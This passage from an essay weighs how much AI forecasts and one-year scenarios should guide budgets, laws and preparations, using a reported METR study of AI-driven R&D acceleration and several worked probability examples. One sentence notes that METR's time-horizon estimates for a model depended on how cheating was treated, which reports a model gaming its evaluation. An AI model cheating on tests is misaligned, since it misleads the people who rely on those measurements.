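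The biggest cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November below 4%.

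The update applied Bayes' rule by keeping, out of thousands of simulated futures, only those that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher among those futures was February 2027. Adding the condition that AI had multiplied the pace by only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it implied slower growth than in most of those futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

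When a model assigns a probability under 4% to an event that then happens, its futures that include the event may be the right ones, or the model may be wrong in a way that affects all of them. The authors looked for such an error but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly and warned that the post might contain errors. Their methods agree, which is some reassurance, but most of those methods extrapolate from the same year at the same company.

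### How much the METR report should count

If the measurement is sound, a doubling of the pace should count for more as evidence than another year of rising benchmark scores, because people with rival views made different predictions about it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives METR's estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

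Naam suggests that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Bayes' rule can account for such doubts. Suppose AI-driven acceleration on this scale had a 40% chance on the fast view and a 4% chance on the slow view. If the report could appear only when the acceleration was real, a reader who gave the fast view a 50% chance should raise that to 91%. But if there was also a 20% chance of similar evidence without such acceleration, the probability of seeing the report becomes 52% on the fast view and 23% on the slow one, and the reader should move only to 69%. These figures are invented, but they show why two people can accept the same report and reach very different conclusions.

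Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction in which the forecasters moved their dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He changed his mind much less than they did because he had already expected something like METR's finding from what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying. He also argues that past forecasting failures matter less than what happens next. That is fair as advice about preparing for 2027, but past failures still matter for deciding how wide a range to prepare for. Within 12 months, the same group of forecasters had moved its dates later and then sharply earlier, each time for defensible reasons.

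The coming year may not settle the matter either, because the authors' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 20 days after they published the forecast. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the authors could blame delays like this one, while their critics could argue that the forecast was wrong anyway. Both sides would learn more if the authors specified now how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

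## Which decisions can a one-year scenario support?

A one-year scenario is most useful for decisions that people can make and carry out within the year, such as testing a plan or agreeing on a warning sign. It gives much weaker support to decisions about a law or a data centre that will take years to come into use. Some decisions also need a fairly precise probability, while others would be the same across a wide range of probabilities.

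### When is it worth preparing?

Suppose a hospital group would lose £20 million if AI agents broke into its network, and offline backups would prevent the whole loss. If the chance of a break-in next year is *p*, the backups save *p* × £20 million on average. They are worth buying if that is more than they cost:

Prepare if p > cost of preparing / loss prevented

If the backups cost £1 million, the threshold is 5%. One adviser might put the chance of a break-in at 10% and another at 40%, but both should recommend the backups, so the group doesn't need to settle the argument. If the backups cost £8 million, the threshold is 40%. At 10%, the group would be spending £8 million to save £2 million on average, while at 40% it would break even. Better forecasts are then worth paying for because they could change the decision. The *p* in the rule is the total probability of all futures in which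 the backups help, not just the probability of one detailed story.

The rule assumes that the backups work from the first day. If they take *t* months to install and a break-in is equally likely at any point in the year, they prevent only the losses in the remaining months:

Prepare if p > cost / [loss prevented × (1 − t/12)]

| Time to install | Threshold if backups cost £1 million | Threshold if backups cost £8 million |
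|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| 3 months | 7% | 53% |
| 6 months | 10% | 80% |
| 12 months | Never worth it within the year | Never worth it within the year |

If there is a three-month wait for the £8 million backups, even the more worried adviser should advise against them when considering only next year's benefits. Anything that takes a full year to install brings no benefit until after the scenario ends. It may still be a good purchase, but the case for it depends on forecasts for 2028 and later.

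The appliedAI Institute sorts its recommended measures by how likely they are to be needed. It calls some "no-regret" because they are valuable in all three of its projections, and gives others a probability of 95% or 45%. It also charts them by impact and urgency, but the chart doesn't show costs, which also determine whether a measure is worth taking. A measure that is useful in every projection can still cost more than it saves, and one with a 45% chance of being needed is well worth taking if it costs a tenth of the loss it prevents.

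### Testing a policy against several scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science recommends testing a proposed policy against all five of its AI scenarios, noting where it would fail and revising it accordingly. The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a two-hour exercise of this kind on plans such as real-time environmental monitoring with networked sensors. That exercise used the government's scenarios for wireless technology rather than those for AI. A team can repeat a test this short whenever its scenarios go out of date.

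The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used its AI scenarios, and it describes one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed AI would be highly capable, reasoning that the important questions for health and care were how to deploy it, govern it and capture its value. The department kept the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then compared their effects on patients, staff and equity, among other things, and refined the scenarios after interviews with clinicians, regulators and other experts.

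Omitting Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which AI progress slows, saved work. But plans that count on AI to save staff time are most likely to fail in those scenarios, and that kind of failure went untested. The case study shows how officials used the scenarios, but it names no policy that the department changed as a result, so it doesn't show that they decided anything differently.

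The British scenarios would be hard to tell apart in 2027, so a one-year test needs events that could happen within a year. For example, a hospital that relies on one AI supplier could spend an afternoon working out how it would manage if the model became unavailable for two weeks, as Claude Fable did in June 2026.

### Warning signs that trigger a review

The Government Office for Science asks policymakers how they would know which future they were moving towards, and leaves them to choose what to monitor. The appliedAI Institute has published its own list of events after which it plans to reconsider its probabilities. These include AI scoring above 90% on three benchmarks of practical work, a manufacturer announcing at least 50,000 humanoid robots in use, and a conflict disrupting the supply of chips. Staff check leaderboards weekly and company announcements daily. When a listed event occurs,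 they have two weeks to review the evidence. They then revise the probabilities and publish an update if any has changed by more than five percentage points.

Two weeks is short enough to leave most of the year for acting on the result. The triggers are less reliable. One is a METR time horizon above 24 hours, which is beyond what METR's test can measure reliably. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above or below 24 hours depending on how it treated cheating, so the same test result could set off the trigger or not. The institute also says that an expert panel validates significant updates, but elsewhere it says that it plans to set up the panel.

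The five-point rule does not account for how people use the probabilities. If the chance of a plateau doubled from 5% to 10%, the institute would not have to publish an update, although a company with a threshold of 7% should change its plans. A move from 50% to 56% would require an update that might not affect anyone. Organisations that use these projections would do better to set triggers based on the thresholds for their own decisions.

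They can also calculate how strong a warning sign has to be. Suppose the hospital group puts the chance of a break-in at 10% but needs 40% to justify buying the backups. The odds have to rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3, which is a factor of six:

(0.4/0.6) / (0.1/0.9) = 6

The sign must therefore be at least six times as likely to appear if a break-in is coming as if it isn't. A break-in at another hospital that uses the same software might be that informative. A new record on a hacking benchmark probably wouldn't be, since records are common in years with and without break-ins.

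### Budgets and staff

Much of what an annual budget pays for arrives after the period a one-year scenario covers. The appliedAI Institute estimates that public bodies often need 12 to 24 months to buy a significant IT system, and that a data centre typically takes two to four years from decision to operation. A scenario for 2027 can help a ministry decide how much to spend on AI subscriptions that year, but it is little help in judging whether a data centre approved in January will be the right size when it opens.

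One way to deal with this is to pay for the right to decide later. Suppose the hospital group can reserve the £8 million backups for a fee of £1 million. By July it will know whether a break-in is coming, and it will still have time to install them. These are the average costs, in millions of pounds, including any loss from a break-in:

| Choice in January | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 40% |
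|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Buy the backups | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Reserve them and decide in July | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Both advisers should now recommend the reservation, which is the cheapest choice for any probability between about 8% and 88%. Real warnings are less clear and sometimes come too late, so the true range would be narrower. Still, finding a flexible option is often easier than getting two experts to agree on a probability.

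Staffing plans often need a longer view than one year. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the leader of a Cabinet Office foresight team sketches five-year scenarios for analysts' work. That period suits recruitment because a department that hires an analyst in 2027 probably hopes to keep that person well beyond the end of that year.

Research for such plans can also take too long. For *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Douglas and Radukic, 2026), Ipsos asked 105 people from seven industries which AI skills they would need in two, five and ten years. They also discussed scenarios that members of the public had helped to draft. The research, supported by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran from November 2023 to March 2025, and the report came out in January 2026. By then, a two-year outlook from the start of the research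 would have expired, and one from the end had 14 months left. A one-year scenario would have had at most two months left, making it almost useless.

According to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. A scenario for 2027 could help officials decide what next year's courses should teach, which is much easier to change than the 2030 target, but it can't show whether 10 million is the right number. DSIT has set up a Future of Work Unit to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, and officials could use that evidence to decide when to revise the courses.

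### Writing law

Suppose a government starts work in January 2027 on a rule for AI agents in hospitals, and the rule takes effect two years later. A scenario for 2027 ends a year before then. Two forecasts of AI's task time horizon, one assuming it doubles every four months and the other every seven, differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 6 after two. A limit based on what agents can do in December 2027 could therefore be badly out of date when the rule takes effect.

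The same scenario can still help the government decide whether to start drafting. Drafting costs little compared with enforcing a rule, and ministers can drop a draft they don't need, but they can't recover a lost year. Suppose drafting costs £1 million and starting a year earlier would prevent £10 million of harm if the rule proves necessary. Starting early is then worthwhile if the chance that the rule will be needed is above 10%. A plausible account of how agents could cause serious harm in 2027 may be enough to show that it is, even if nobody can say whether the chance is 20% or 50%. A finished draft would also let the government respond faster after an incident.

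Starting early is also risky. *The closing window for AI governance*, an essay by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend. It warns that the EU's efforts may be premature and could tie institutions to an approach that doesn't suit how AI develops. Legislators can reduce this risk by drafting the duties and powers first and leaving technical limits to guidance that regulators can revise.

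One-year scenarios are more useful for applying laws that already exist. For example, before the EU's rules for high-risk AI start in December 2027, a regulator can use a scenario for that year to decide which systems its inspectors should learn about first.

### Common misuses

Planners sometimes treat one narrative as the plan. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022), Steven Popper of RAND describes how this happens at the Pentagon. The armed services negotiate a set of planning scenarios in a costly process, and once they have approved the set, nobody wants to reopen the argument. Uncertainties missing from the scenarios are then missing from the planning too. The Government Office for Science hopes its scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for the whole British government. That would make departments' plans easier to compare, but every department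 would then overlook the same uncertainties.

Working with a single scenario can change people's judgement even when they have no reason to think it likely. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops for US transport planners. They randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, so the assignment gave the expert no reason to think that scenario more likely than a colleague's. At a workshop held at a port, the experts judged 15 investments before and after working with their scenario. When they changed their minds, 63% of the changes favoured the investment if it suited their scenario, and 69% went against it if the scenario made it wasteful.

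Another mistake is to cite scenarios as evidence. In its essay, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues for urgent action partly because all its scenarios show rapid transformation. But CFG chose which scenarios to write and left out some it found plausible, so the agreement among them partly reflects its choices. The essay's figures on the growth of computing power are better evidence because they don't depend on which scenarios CFG wrote.

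Readers can also wrongly take a missed date as proof that an event will never come. The invented forecast earlier gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2030. If 2027 ends without AGI, the chance by the end of 2030 falls to 35/75, or 47%, while the chance for 2028 alone rises from 15% to 20%. A company with a threshold of 40% for the whole period should keep preparing if the missed date is the only new evidence. Evidence that progress had also been slower than expected would lower both figures.

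### Do scenarios improve decisions or mainly persuade people?

Sceptics object that scenarios mainly persuade. A vivid story can win support for something its writers already wanted, and organisations reward stories that do. Popper observes that foresight offices often open with much publicity and then decline, and that those that survive have created demand for their work inside the organisation. An office can create demand by improving decisions or by telling colleagues what they want to hear. The "regular demand" that the Government Office for Science reports for its scenarios is therefore weak evidence that they improve decisions.

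Researchers have little better evidence. Frith and Tapinos (2020) find that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but rarely shows how its steps lead to results. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a scenario that convinced managers to invest in retail locations, but treats it as an anecdote. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on the subject and called for more research. One field study linked scenario planning to higher profits and faster growth, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

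The best evidence in favour comes from another of the transport workshops. Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how a federal agency should invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The experts could recommend committing to specific projects, setting aside money without naming any, or something in between. They chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time after considering several scenarios. Support for one of the more flexible options almost doubled, to 23%. Flexibility is valuable when the future is hard to predict, as the reservation fee shows.

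But the experiment had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also stated which options were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. Nobody knows whether the new choices were better, since the investments were meant to serve the next 30 years. In the other two workshops, most judgements changed but average confidence barely moved, so the scenarios did not make the experts more cautious overall.

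Scenarios made forecasts worse in an experiment where the best forecast was known. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, showed 68 business students 20 weeks of sales for six products, then asked them to forecast the next week's demand and divide a limited production capacity among the products. Some students also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. Sales varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students without scenarios were off by 17 units on average, and those with scenarios by about 24. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions and were just as overconfident about their forecasts as those without.

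The students apparently believed whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. After a good week, the optimistic story seemed to confirm a rise that was due to chance. AI planners could easily do the same if they read a fast and a slow scenario just after a model has set a record. The experiment was a harsh test, though, because demand did not depend on the stories. A hospital can learn something it had not considered from a scenario about an AI supplier's possible failure, but a story about random sales figures offers no such information.

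There is enough evidence to say that scenarios change people's judgements, but not that they improve them. One-year scenarios would be easier to test than most because the results arrive soon. In January, a government could randomly choose half of its policy teams to work with scenarios, while the rest spent the same amount of time in ordinary discussion. All the teams would then set budgets and warning signs for the year. In December, the government could compare how much the two groups had spent on preparing and how much they had lost to events they had not prepared for. The test would need many teams facing different risks, or one large shock could decide the result.
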